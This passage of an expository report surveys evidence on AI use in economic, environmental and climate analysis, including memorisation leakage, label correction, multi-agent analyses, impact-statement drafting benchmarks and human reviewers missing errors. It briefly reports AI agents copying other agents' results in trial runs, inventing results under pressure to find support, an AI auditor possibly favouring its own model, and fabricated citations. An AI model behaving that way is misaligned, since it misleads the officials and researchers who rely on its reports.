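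Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, call the general condition for a fair test "no training leakage". A model's score on a set of documents shows how it would do on new ones only if it gained no advantage from training on the test documents. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore everything after a bill's introduction, it still completed 330. For financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised the number of word-for-word completions from 60 to 73.

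They also report that GPT-4o correctly predicted whether the House would pass a bill 91.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of memory than the word-for-word completions, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, so a program that always predicted failure would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Researchers can avoid leakage by testing a fixed, published version of a model only on documents written after its release. They can also use documents that were never public, such as a ministry's internal case notes. A random sample from a known collection gives a fair score too, but only for that collection. If the island's ministry wants to know whether a chatbot can forecast winter demand, the simplest test is to save its forecast in October and compare it with the grid operator's records in spring.

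### How labels change an estimate

Suppose the ministry receives 10,000 public comments on its fuel tax and wants to know how many people oppose it. A language model can label every comment in an afternoon, and an economist can use the labels as data. Ludwig and colleagues distinguish this from forecasting because the correct label, the one a careful expert would give after reading the comment, already exists in principle.

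They had four models label the bills by policy area, using prompts that varied in, for example, the answer format they asked for or whether they told the model to think step by step. For each combination of model and prompt, they estimated how much more or less likely Democrats were than other members to sponsor bills on government operations. After they excluded the most extreme tenth of the combinations, the estimates ranged from 1.4 percentage points less likely to 0.3 points more likely. The bills were the same each time, so the labels alone caused the difference. An economist who had tried only one prompt with one model would not have seen this variation.

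A high accuracy rate doesn't solve this. Suppose the ministry has 1,000 comments from the countryside and 1,000 from towns, and 400 in each group oppose the tax. The model labels every town comment correctly but mistakes 100 supportive rural comments for opposition, perhaps because they begin with a complaint about bus services. It is right 95% of the time, but it reports 50% opposition in the countryside and 40% in towns, and the ministry may design a rural rebate in response to a difference that doesn't exist. If the model had instead mislabelled 50 supportive comments in each group, it would have overstated opposition but correctly found no difference between them.

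### Correcting the labels with a small sample

Ludwig and colleagues recommend a validation sample, a random subset of the items that people label themselves. The economist uses it to measure the model's average error and subtracts that error from the result. For a simple average, the correction is

corrected mean = model's average over all items + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

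Suppose the model labels 30% of 10,000 comments as positive. People then label a random sample of 500 and find 24% positive, while the model labels 31% of the same 500 positive. The model's labels are therefore seven percentage points too high on average, and

30% + (24% − 31%) = 23%

The corrected figure differs slightly from the 24% that people found in the sample because it adjusts for a chance difference between the sample and the full set. The model counts 31% of comments as positive in the sample and 30% in the full set.

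Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of the 500 comments. Another random 500 would contain somewhat different mistakes and give a correction of perhaps six or eight points. How much it varies depends on how often the model and the people disagree, including disagreements that cancel out in the average:

| In the sample of 500 | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrongly labels 35 comments positive and misses none | 23% | about ±2.2 points |
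| Model wrongly labels 60 positive and misses 25 | 23% | about ±3.5 points |
| Human labels only, without the model | 24% | about ±3.7 points |

In the first row, the model's labels reduce the uncertainty as much as labelling about 900 more comments by hand would. In the second row, they hardly help. If the 10,000 comments are a sample of a larger population, that adds some uncertainty too, but much less, because there are so many of them.

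The same idea works for comparisons and regressions, where the economist estimates how the model's errors vary with, for example, the sponsor's party. Ludwig and colleagues tested it on repeated samples of 5,000 bills, with human labels for 250 of them. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of samples. With uncorrected labels from GPT-5-nano, the intervals typically did so in 78% of samples, and in fewer than 40% for some combinations of prompt and question. After correction, the typical rate was 93%. The corrected estimates were also always more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's labels added information. Samples of 125 bills gave similar results.

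The method also makes it less tempting to search for a convenient prompt, because the corrected results from every prompt estimate the same quantity, though some do so more precisely. Without correction, an economist could try 50 prompts and report the one with the most striking result.

The correction works only if the sample is random, since 500 comments picked because they were easy to read would understate the errors. Any mistakes in the human labels carry over into the result. The method also corrects only the average, so if the ministry wants to write to everyone who opposed the tax, it will still write to some of the wrong people.

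Some concepts are so vague that two careful readers would disagree about them. An economist might define such a concept as whatever a particular model returns. Ludwig and colleagues object that this avoids the question of what the economist wants to measure, and that the definition would change with the next model.

### Many agents, one dataset

Besides labelling text, an agent can do the whole analysis, from choosing the variables to writing the report. Like a human analyst, it then makes many choices that economists disagree about. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites a study in which 29 human teams examined the same data on football referees. Twenty teams found significant evidence that darker-skinned players received more red cards, and nine did not.

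Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used AI agents to repeat a similar exercise from finance. The original took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined work. The new version used 150 Claude agents, cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. Every agent received ten years of trades and price quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, and estimated the yearly change in six features of the market. Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents from one another because some had found and copied others' results in trial runs.

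The agents nearly agreed on some questions, such as the gap between the quoted buying and selling prices, where the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.43 percentage points. For trading volume, the middle half spanned 10.7 points, almost entirely because some agents counted the dollars traded and found a rise of 6.1% a year, while others counted shares and found a fall of 4.6%. Both results can be right, because people can trade fewer shares for more money if the price of a share rises by about 11% a year. A minister who read only that "trading volume fell by 4.6% a year" wouldn't know that an equally reasonable measure rose.

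The choice of measure often depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, every agent running Claude Opus 4.6 used one family of measures, while 87% of those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another. In a separate check, 34 of 35 OpenAI agents counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A ministry that ran one model five times and got the same answer each time might therefore have learned mainly which measure that model tends to use. The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people did. None of the 150 Claude agents expressed results as relative changes, whereas 58% of the human teams did, although the wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference.

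Gao and Xiao then had other AI systems review the reports. When the agents revised their work, 42% changed a measure, but the estimates stayed about as far apart as before. Showing the agents the five highest-rated reports sharply narrowed the spread for several measures, apparently because the agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

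An agent's instructions can also influence its conclusion. Bertran and colleagues used four models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Some prompts called the hypothesis implausible, while others encouraged the agent to search for a specification that supported it. The share of analyses that reported support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second kind of prompt than with the first, depending on the dataset. Changing only whether the prompt called the hypothesis plausible or implausible made much less difference. If an official asks an agent to "find evidence that the fuel tax works", the agent will probably report some.

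An AI auditor rejected a third of these runs for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity. The rejection rate was 23% with neutral instructions and 57% with the strongest encouragement to find support. Analyses that passed the audit still disagreed with each other, and those on a question about television news and political views disagreed even about the direction of the effect. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested. It rejected 18% of the Sonnet runs, a lower share than for any other model. The Sonnet runs may have been better, or the auditor may have been lenient towards analyses that resemble its own.

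Agents don't always disagree this much. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) asked newer agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question on which 73 human teams had earlier disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Its subtitle describes the agents as "Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent". The spread of results evidently depends on the question, and a ministry can't tell from a single report whether the choice of method matters much for its own.

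### Code that runs but estimates the wrong quantity

Choosing between dollars and shares is a matter of judgement, but some choices are wrong. Suppose the island's fuel tax makes people drive 3% less and switch to cars that use 2% less petrol per kilometre, so petrol sales fall by about 5%. An agent estimates the effect from household records. It controls for distance driven because distance predicts petrol use very well, so it compares households that drive equally far. The code runs and the statistical fit improves, but the estimated effect of the tax is 2% instead of about 5%.

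The estimate is correct only for the petrol the tax saves among people who haven't changed how far they drive. Controlling for distance driven removed the savings that come from driving less. Economists call this a post-treatment control, because the policy itself can change the variable. Distance driven in the year before the tax was announced would have been a reasonable control. The code contains no programming mistakes, so to find the problem a reviewer has to ask whether the policy could have affected each control.

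Leaving out a needed control can be worse. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (2026) uses a well-known American job-training programme as an example. A randomised experiment found that the training raised 1978 earnings by $1,794. If an analyst instead uses a single, correct line of code to subtract the average earnings of people in a general household survey from those of the trainees, the training appears to reduce earnings by $15,205. The people in the survey were a very different group, and most of them earned far more before the programme began.

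*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) examined 108 cases in which a model had specified an analysis incorrectly. The model left out necessary controls in 42 cases, chose the wrong treatment variable in 22, and included controls it should not have used, such as post-treatment ones, in ten. Its approach could often still give a reasonable estimate, and the median error in the estimates was 13.5%. In some of the other mistakes, the model chose the right method but used the wrong technical term for the effect.

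*CausalVerify* (2026) measures separately whether the code runs and whether it recovers the right coefficient. An estimate counts as correct if it is within 50% of a reference value. For a true effect of 5%, an estimate of 3% would pass, but the 2% in the petrol example would not. Of 45 complete responses from a Gemini model, 25 had code that ran and gave an estimate meeting this generous standard.

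Structured checks can help the same model do much better. In the job-training paper's evaluation, software guided Claude Sonnet 4.6 through a fixed series of diagnostic tests, such as whether the people being compared were similar enough. The model then recovered the true effect in nine of ten datasets. A second agent used the tests to classify 192 of 231 estimates as satisfactory, and these had significantly smaller errors than the 39 it classified as unsatisfactory. The software's creators ran this evaluation themselves, on data where the true effect was known.

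### Reproducing published papers

Agents perform best when someone else has already decided what to estimate. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers. Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, reproduced 93.4% of the individual results and every tested result in 78% of the papers. The study also included ten results that nobody could reproduce because the data or code was incomplete. Both agents identified all ten as impossible to reproduce, where a model could have made up a number.

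*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) set a harder task by withholding the original code, so the agents had to write the analysis themselves from the text and data of 48 papers in leading economics and political science journals. They recovered a large share of the findings about an effect's direction. They produced usable results for 92% to 100% of the papers, depending on the system, but only 66% to 90% of the individual table cells. Reproducing papers this way is skilled, tedious work, and few economists have time for it.

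A reproduced result can still depend on a questionable choice, such as Reinhart and Rogoff's equal weighting of countries. Gao and Xiao therefore had agents reproduce ten papers from a leading management journal and then vary the analysis. One agent listed the possible choices, such as which years to include or how to define the outcome. Another discarded the invalid ones before anyone had seen a result. This left 1,755 versions across the ten papers, at a cost of $28 to $96 per paper.

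The agents reproduced the main estimate of every paper. In nine of the ten, most of the alternative versions also kept the sign of the main result. Statistical significance held less often, and the share of versions that kept both the sign and the significance ranged from zero to 78%. The papers mostly didn't discuss the choices that affected the results most. Five explicitly said that a result was robust when their own data did not support this. One selected its sample using a variable that the policy under study could have changed, much as the agent did when it controlled for distance driven.

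Gao and Xiao stress that a result that depends on a defensible choice is not evidence of misconduct. The ten papers were not one random sample, since the researchers picked three while building the system and two for their subject matter. The percentages also depend on which alternatives the agents thought of, and each version counts equally even if it hardly differs from another.

A reviewing agent found five faults in the agents' own work that were serious enough to make the results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major faults. One agent had built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, but the real effect contaminated it. Another had presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, but the reviewing agent caught them before any person had looked at the code.

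Memory may make agents look better at reproducing papers than they are. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) warns that its models had probably read most of the papers they re-analysed, and that it has no test to distinguish recall from analysis. In *EconCausal* (2025), commercial models could name the title, an author and the journal in 22.7% of cases from a short description of a study's setting and variables. It offers some reassurance, because models that recognised the paper behind a question were not consistently more likely to answer it correctly. But a model can remember a finding without remembering its source, so agents may still do less well on a ministry's new question than on a famous paper.

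## Environment: impact assessments, climate evidence and learned forecasts

AI systems now help to write environmental analysis, summarise climate research and forecast the weather. Environmental analysis depends more than economic analysis on facts about a particular place, such as which birds nest beside a planned substation. An economist who doubts an estimate can often rerun the analysis on the same data, but somebody checking an environmental claim may have to visit the site.

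### What AI tools do in an impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment predicts how a project would affect its surroundings, so that a government can consider the effects before deciding whether to approve it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an environmental impact statement for major federal actions with significant effects. The statement explains why the project is needed, compares it with alternatives (including doing nothing), describes the current environment and predicts the consequences. It is often several hundred pages long and may take specialists years to prepare.

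The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is developing a set of AI tools for this work called PermitAI. One answers plain-language searches of more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of reviews, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). Others process public comments or draft sections of new statements. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up* calls for closer scrutiny of the project, but accepts that easier searching could help the public as well as the agencies.

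Other countries and institutions are trying similar tools. *Natural language processing in impact assessment* (Hung, Kumar and Fischer, 2026) reviews tools that practitioners presented at a 2025 conference and in related articles. The World Bank has an assistant that drafts documents for its environmental specialists to correct. Other systems translate consultation papers into African languages or compare successive drafts of a plan with the public comments on it. Many of the tools for screening projects and analysing documents are still pilots or experiments.

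### Questions about impact statements

The laboratory's researchers began by testing whether language models could answer questions about such documents. Meyur, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting*, built NEPAQuAD, a set of 1,590 questions about nine impact statements. Experts picked ten passages from each statement, and GPT-4 wrote questions and reference answers about them. Five models then answered with no document, with the whole statement, with three passages that software had retrieved, or with the exact passage behind the question. Their scores, in percent, were:

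| Model | No document | Whole statement | Retrieved passages | Exact passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.0 | 63.7 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 75.2 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.8 | 65.9 | 75.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 66.4 | 59.5 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.0 | 61.8 | 72.9 | 75.3 |

Three of the five models did worse when given the whole statement than when given no text. Length is part of the reason, since the longest statement has over 600,000 tokens and GPT-4 and Claude could take in only 128,000. The researchers cut the rest, which may have contained the answer. Retrieved passages worked almost as well as the exact passage. Current models accept much longer texts and would probably score higher throughout.

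A model could score in the sixties without knowing anything about the place, which may explain why the first column looks surprisingly good for models that had seen nothing about the project. Half of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing alone would get about half of those right. For many of the others, general knowledge of environmental reviews may be enough for a partly correct answer.

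The reference answers are also imperfect. When experts checked 100 of the finished entries, a majority judged seven answers wrong, and the experts were unanimous about only 71. One published example shows how such errors arise. It uses a passage about a project to upgrade the heating and power supply at Fort Wainwright, an army post in Alaska. The passage describes the surrounding borough as the region's commercial centre and a hub for distant villages, but one of GPT-4's questions gives this role to the army post, and another gives it to the project. The first mistake is easy to believe because a large army post could well be a regional hub, so a reader would notice it only by checking the passage.

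### Drafts that read better than they are

Writing a section of an environmental impact statement is harder than answering questions about one. *DraftNEPABench* (Acharya, Lakha and colleagues), which the laboratory developed with OpenAI and presented in May 2026, tests agents on 102 such writing tasks. For each task, an agent had to write part of a real impact statement from the reference documents used for the published version. The average section is 1,266 words long and has six references. Nineteen specialists wrote the instructions and grading criteria.

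Three language models graded every draft from 1 to 5. A 2 means an incomplete draft with multiple factual errors, a 3 a partly correct one, and a 4 a mostly correct one. Averaging the three graders' scores gives:

| System | Accuracy | Clarity | References | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with simple retrieval | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemini CLI (agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
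| Codex CLI (agent, GPT-5) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Claude Code (agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 3.5 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

GPT-5 gained one point in accuracy when it worked as an agent that could plan, open documents and revise its draft. Every system scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Accuracy differs by about one and a half points between the first and last rows, while clarity differs by only 0.6. A reader who judged the drafts by how clear and formal they sounded would therefore have trouble telling GPT-5's error-filled drafts from those of Gemini's agent.

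The paper's own combined clarity scores look wrong. GPT-5's is 4.11, which can't be an average because it is higher than all three graders' scores (4.04, 3.95 and 3.46). The paper's combined accuracy scores agree closely with the averages above.

Specialists also graded drafts for 25 of the tasks. For each agent, they saw only the draft that the language models had rated highest. They gave Claude Code 4.10, a good score, Gemini CLI 3.43 and Codex CLI 3.19. Acharya and colleagues say the specialists' ranking is consistent with the models', but all three models, including Google's, had put Codex CLI ahead of Gemini CLI. With 25 tasks, the 0.24 difference between those two could easily be due to chance, so the test establishes only that Claude Code ranked first.

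Some of the low marks were undeserved. In certain cases, the published statement used as the standard lacked citations or relied on outdated rules. The language models marked agents down for differing from the standard when they had found newer information on the web, though the specialists were told to accept such information. All three companies have released more capable models since the test.

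OpenAI (2026) reports that the experts found such agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. If five hours is 15%, a subsection takes about 33 hours. Codex produced its draft in eight minutes on average, so nearly all of the remaining time is work the draft doesn't replace. OpenAI also expects approval times for federally reviewed projects to fall from months to weeks, but a 15% saving in drafting would contribute little to that. The company acknowledges that models may not point out incomplete, inconsistent or outdated sources unless told to.

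### The wrong bay, the missing survey and the sentence that fits anywhere

The specialists repeatedly criticised the agents' drafts for problems with specific facts, misplaced data and incorrect citations. Suppose the island's ministry chooses the undersea cable, which will come ashore in a small bay, and asks an agent to draft the impact assessment.

The draft may describe the wrong place, for example by listing seabirds that nest on the mainland coast or a seagrass meadow in the next bay. One sample question in NEPAQuAD asks for the aquatic species likely to be present within 50 miles of a project. A model can often answer this from general descriptions of where species live. But that radius covers about 7,850 square miles, and the cable will disturb a strip of seabed in one bay. The model could list only species that live elsewhere in the circle. It could also omit a species that lives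 in the bay.

The draft may also cite a study that doesn't exist, such as a 2019 survey of the bay's seabirds. A fabricated reference may not affect the main result of a medical paper, but in an impact assessment it can make people think the bay has been surveyed when it hasn't, so that nobody sends a biologist there before construction starts.

General text is a problem even when it's true. "Construction noise may temporarily disturb marine mammals, but effects should be minor with appropriate mitigation" would fit almost any cable, and a reviewer can't call it false, but it doesn't mention which animals use the bay, how many there are or when they breed. If seals give birth on the beach in November and the cable ship arrives then, the effect may not be minor. An agent without a survey of the bay can still write a full page on marine mammals, whereas a biologist without one would probably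 ask for it.

### What impact-assessment researchers worry about

Hung and colleagues collected the concerns of people who do this work, including missed or wrong classifications, invented answers and misinterpretations. For example, a screening tool that overlooks an activity in a project's description could exempt the project from a full assessment.

Practitioners also asked how to review AI-written documents from other people, including the public. Campaign groups already use AI to write objections to planning applications. A reviewer can't tell from a finished document what instructions and data produced it. Hung and colleagues therefore think that reviewers and decision-makers need to see both, while a short note that the author used AI may be enough for general readers. Seeing the prompt would help in the cable example. If it contained only the project's name and location, the list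 of seabirds can't have come from a survey. If it included a survey, the reviewer would still have to check the list against it.

They say users are responsible for quality and must supply good data and clear instructions, verify the result and tell others how they used AI. They call prompt quality "always the most important factor" in the quality of the output. The evidence supports this only in part. In NEPAQuAD, giving models the exact passage raised scores by 6 to 18 points compared with giving them no document, so the input matters. But in the drafting test, all three agents received the same detailed instructions from specialists, and their accuracy still ranged from 2.6 to 3.5. A user can write an excellent prompt and still get a poor draft because they chose the wrong system, or because no current system can do the task well.

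Hung and colleagues add that experts in the loop are effective only if they have a critical attitude, the relevant information and an organisation that will investigate a warning and change course.

### Which limits engineering can remove

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research on climate change for governments, but its authors can't keep up with the literature. The number of studies cited was equal to about 60% of the climate research in a major index for the first assessment, and around 15% for the sixth. Authors may have become more selective, but they may also have missed important findings. The main reports of the sixth assessment are each more than 2,000 pages long, so their readers could also benefit from help.

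In *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, Al Khourdajie (2025) examines what AI could do for both groups. He divides the weaknesses of language models into addressable ones, which better engineering can reduce, and inherent ones, which come from how current models work and require rules and careful users.

Factual errors are only partly addressable. A chatbot will make fewer simple mistakes if it has to answer from the text of an IPCC report, but Al Khourdajie considers the tendency to produce plausible falsehoods inherent, because the model predicts likely text and doesn't consult verified facts. Similarly, developers can reduce the bias that comes from training text covering some regions and languages better than others, but they probably can't eliminate it.

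He also considers the loss of scientific nuance inherent. A model summarising a debate may present the majority's view as unanimous, because that is the more common pattern in text. Having models write out their reasoning doesn't fully solve this, since they may have reached the answer another way.

The two groups are less distinct than the terms suggest. Kalai and colleagues, for instance, argue that developers can train a model to abstain instead of inventing an answer. Al Khourdajie himself advises developers to copy key findings word for word, together with their statements of uncertainty. Conventional software can do the copying, so a chatbot can keep the nuance of a key finding even if its language model would have lost it. Copying works less well when no single sentence in the report answers the user's question, because the chatbot then has to combine several findings and no existing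 statement of uncertainty covers the combination.

### How models handle the IPCC's confidence terms

The IPCC uses standard terms to describe how certain its findings are. Confidence, from "very low" to "very high", reflects the evidence behind a finding and how far the experts agree. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A summary that changes "likely" to "will" leaves out a chance of up to one in three that the finding is wrong.

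*ClimateX* (2023), by Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, tested whether language models can identify the confidence levels that experts assign to climate statements. It contains 8,094 statements from IPCC reports, each with its confidence level. The best result was 47% correct, and the models consistently overstated confidence in statements that the IPCC rates low or medium. An official who relied on such a model could mistake a tentative finding for an established one. These models are now several generations old, and a chatbot given the report can look up the level.

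A chatbot that has the text can still misread it. Al Khourdajie cites experiments in which even chatbots built for climate questions struggled with the concept of "acceleration" in IPCC reports. If the sea around the island rises by 4 millimetres every year, it is rising at a steady rate. If it rises by 4 millimetres this year, 5 next year and 6 the year after, the rise is accelerating. The two findings are worded similarly but have different consequences for the height of a sea wall. One specialised system, ChatClimate, answers mainly from the IPCC's latest full assessment and is designed to preserve the references and confidence levels.

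*WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026) describes a broader test, ELLE, which has 1,130 questions and answers across 16 environmental subfields and assesses answers for professionalism, clarity and feasibility. A high score for clarity or feasibility would give a ministry little evidence that an answer is factually correct. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* itself covers the enforcement of environmental law, and argues that a test for that purpose must combine technical facts, legal rules and reasoning about evidence.

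### The IPCC as producer or assessor

Al Khourdajie proposes two roles for the IPCC, which could take on both. As a producer, it would use AI tools to screen papers or map which topics and regions the research covers. It would choose only tools that others had validated, document how it used them and leave the synthesis to its authors. As an assessor, it would judge AI-made analyses published by other researchers in the same way as any other paper. Its authors would then need to know enough about the methods to recognise their weaknesses.

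The producer role can affect the conclusions even if no AI system writes any of the report. Suppose that 80 of 100 studies on a question find an effect and 20 don't. If most of the 20 are in Spanish, and a screening tool trained on English papers misses 10 of the 20, the authors will see 89% agreement instead of 80% and may state a higher confidence than the evidence supports. Al Khourdajie raises the open question of how author teams should judge the amount and consistency of evidence that an AI tool has selected. People who search by hand also miss studies in languages they can't read, but a documented tool lets someone repeat the search and measure what it missed.

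His two roles don't require the people who check an AI product to be different from those who make it. If the IPCC produced an evidence map and its own authors then relied on it, the map might be used without anyone outside the IPCC having examined it. The Government Analysis Function's rule that an independent person must check the analyst's work would prevent this. The IPCC could, for example, have a different team screen a random sample of the papers by hand.

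So far, the IPCC has agreed to discuss the use of AI. According to IISD's *IPCC Agrees Working Group Report Outlines, No Decision on Delivery Timeline*, government delegates in early 2025 approved two workshops on methods of assessment, one on emerging technologies such as AI and one on Indigenous and other knowledge systems. A proposed aim was to evaluate whether AI could be part of the IPCC's work and, if so, with what safeguards. Approving a workshop does not commit the IPCC to using AI. Background material from the IPCC (2026) covers AI practice within the panel, the UN's ethical principles and the guidance on generative AI that UNEP issued for its own global assessment. Al Khourdajie thinks common rules are more urgent because many scientists already use public AI tools in their own ways.

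### A false remark about meat supply

A 2025 simulation contains a small example of an AI error that a person missed. In *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models*, Zeng, Brown and colleagues connected language-model agents to a conventional land-use model, in which simulated farmers and other land users compete for land and produce meat, crops and other goods. The agents play the institutions around these land users, including an environmental group, a farmers' association and a government body that sets targets and divides the budget between meat production and protected areas.

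A human user can take over any of these roles. In the experiment, one person with expertise in land-use governance played the researcher, who analyses the data and advises everyone else. An AI assistant could answer questions, analyse data and turn the conversation into a report, which the user could edit before sending.

The user's first report kept the assistant's suggestion that there were "significant fluctuations observed over the years" in the meat supply. In fact, the supply started low and rose steadily towards its target. The user could have seen this in a chart, but the system's language models had no access to the plots.

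Zeng and colleagues say that a model without access to the charts has to calculate a measure of fluctuation, such as the standard deviation. The standard deviation might not have helped, because it ignores the order of the years. Supplies of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 tonnes rise steadily and supplies of 50, 90, 60, 80 and 70 tonnes jump up and down, but both series have a standard deviation of about 14. Counting the years in which supply fell would distinguish them, since the first series has none and the second has two.

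In an earlier run, an agent took the human researcher's role and made a related mistake by comparing the targets with the average supply over the whole period. For example, if supply rises steadily from 60 to 100 tonnes and the target is 100, the average is 80, so a policy that reached its target would appear to have missed it by 20%.

The remark about fluctuations probably did little harm. Zeng and colleagues think its influence may have been trivial, and the user's first report didn't recommend a specific budget or target. An illustrative experiment with one user isn't enough to estimate how often people miss such errors. But this user missed one despite knowing the subject, having the data and being able to delete the phrase in a second. Farming reports often mention fluctuating supply, so the phrase would have looked normal to someone who didn't compare it with the chart.

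### Forecasts learned from past weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each box will change. A learned weather model learns from decades of global weather maps to predict the next map from the current one, typically six hours ahead, without using those equations. For a ten-day forecast, it makes 40 predictions in a row, using each predicted map as the input for the next. It runs far faster than a conventional model, and on most days the best learned models are at least as accurate.

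The maps look realistic because the model was trained on many thousands of fronts and storms and reproduces their shapes well. Its forecasts of extremes can still be too mild, partly because developers often train such models to minimise the average squared error, which favours forecasts between the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to bring 40 or 100 millimetres of rain, a forecast of 70 has an average squared error of 900, while a forecast of 40 or 100 has one of 1,800. The model therefore learns to predict 70, which is 30 millimetres too low if the heavier rain falls.

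The other cause is that a learned model has to extrapolate from weaker storms when it forecasts one stronger than any in its training data. A solver has no special difficulty with such a storm in principle, because the same equations apply.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another with all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 removed, meaning those with sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which had sustained winds of at least 252 kilometres per hour.

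The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the one trained without strong cyclones couldn't accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. A buyer who compared only the overall scores would have found no reason to prefer either. The researchers also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from a single ocean region. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, so they had evidently learned from storms elsewhere. This is encouraging for a place like the island, whose own records may be short, but it doesn't help with a storm stronger than any on record anywhere.

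Some newer learned models produce many possible forecasts instead of averaging the possibilities into one, so one map may show 40 millimetres of rain and another 100. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts introduced such a system in 2025. It also runs learned models alongside its conventional one, so forecasters can see when their predictions of a storm differ.

Producing more forecasts doesn't add the missing storms to the record. Developers could add storms simulated by a solver, but the learned model would also learn any errors in the simulation. The problem is greater for climate than for weather because future conditions may fall outside the training record. The island's ministry might, for example, use a learned model to decide how strong a storm the cable station must withstand in 2070, when the climate may be unlike any the model was trained on.

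## How often human reviewers catch the errors

An error in an AI-written draft does no harm if a reviewer finds it before anyone acts on the draft. In experiments, reviewers miss many errors, even when they are experts, have the data and know to look for mistakes.

### Experts checking published papers

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, ran the experiment most similar to reviewing a policy analysis. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of about three people. Each team received a published paper in economics, political science or psychology, with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further tests. The organisers chose papers they already knew had coding errors, such as a faulty merge of two datasets or control variables that didn't match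 the text.

Human-only teams couldn't use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and couldn't read the paper or look at the code themselves. They were in much the same position as an official who knows an analysis only from an agent's account of it.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
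| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. A major error is one that could affect the estimates, such as a mistake in the main variable. The size of the gap is uncertain. It is about one error per team after adjusting for differences between the teams, but an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, reported 0.7. Human-only teams that used Stata, a statistics program, found significantly more major errors than any other group, so the advantage may depend on which software people know.

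The average team missed 85% of the errors that the organisers knew about. Based on the adjusted differences between groups, human-only teams missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%. The gap between the human-only and AI-assisted teams could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that ChatGPT made careful people worse at finding errors is mixed, and there is no sign that it made them better.

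A detection rate of 22% is barely above the 20% at which the $20,000 check in the earlier example broke even, although hiring three researchers for a day would probably cost much less than $20,000. The teams also had other tasks to finish in those seven hours, and they became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did. An assurer with two weeks and knowledge of the subject should find more errors.

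The AI-assisted teams took slightly longer on average to reproduce the results, though again the difference could be due to chance. In later focus groups, participants from these teams nevertheless said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

The teams used ChatGPT versions from 2024, so the 37% is probably out of date. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, newer agents can do this kind of work. But someone can run a paper's code, get the published number and still not notice that the code merges two datasets wrongly.

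### Why a reviewer passes over a wrong number

Reviewers rarely have time to look up every claim, so they look up the ones that seem doubtful. A wrong claim that seems plausible therefore stays in the report, even if the reviewer could have disproved it in a minute.

Good writing makes claims seem less doubtful. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) says academic reviewers have long taken clear prose as a sign of clear thought, which worked tolerably while writing well took effort. He thinks reviewers should now mostly ignore the writing. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes researchers asking Claude to choose the most relevant papers and summarise them in 1,500 words. The result seemed competent at first, but only readers who knew the field could see its faults, and fixing them meant reading the papers.

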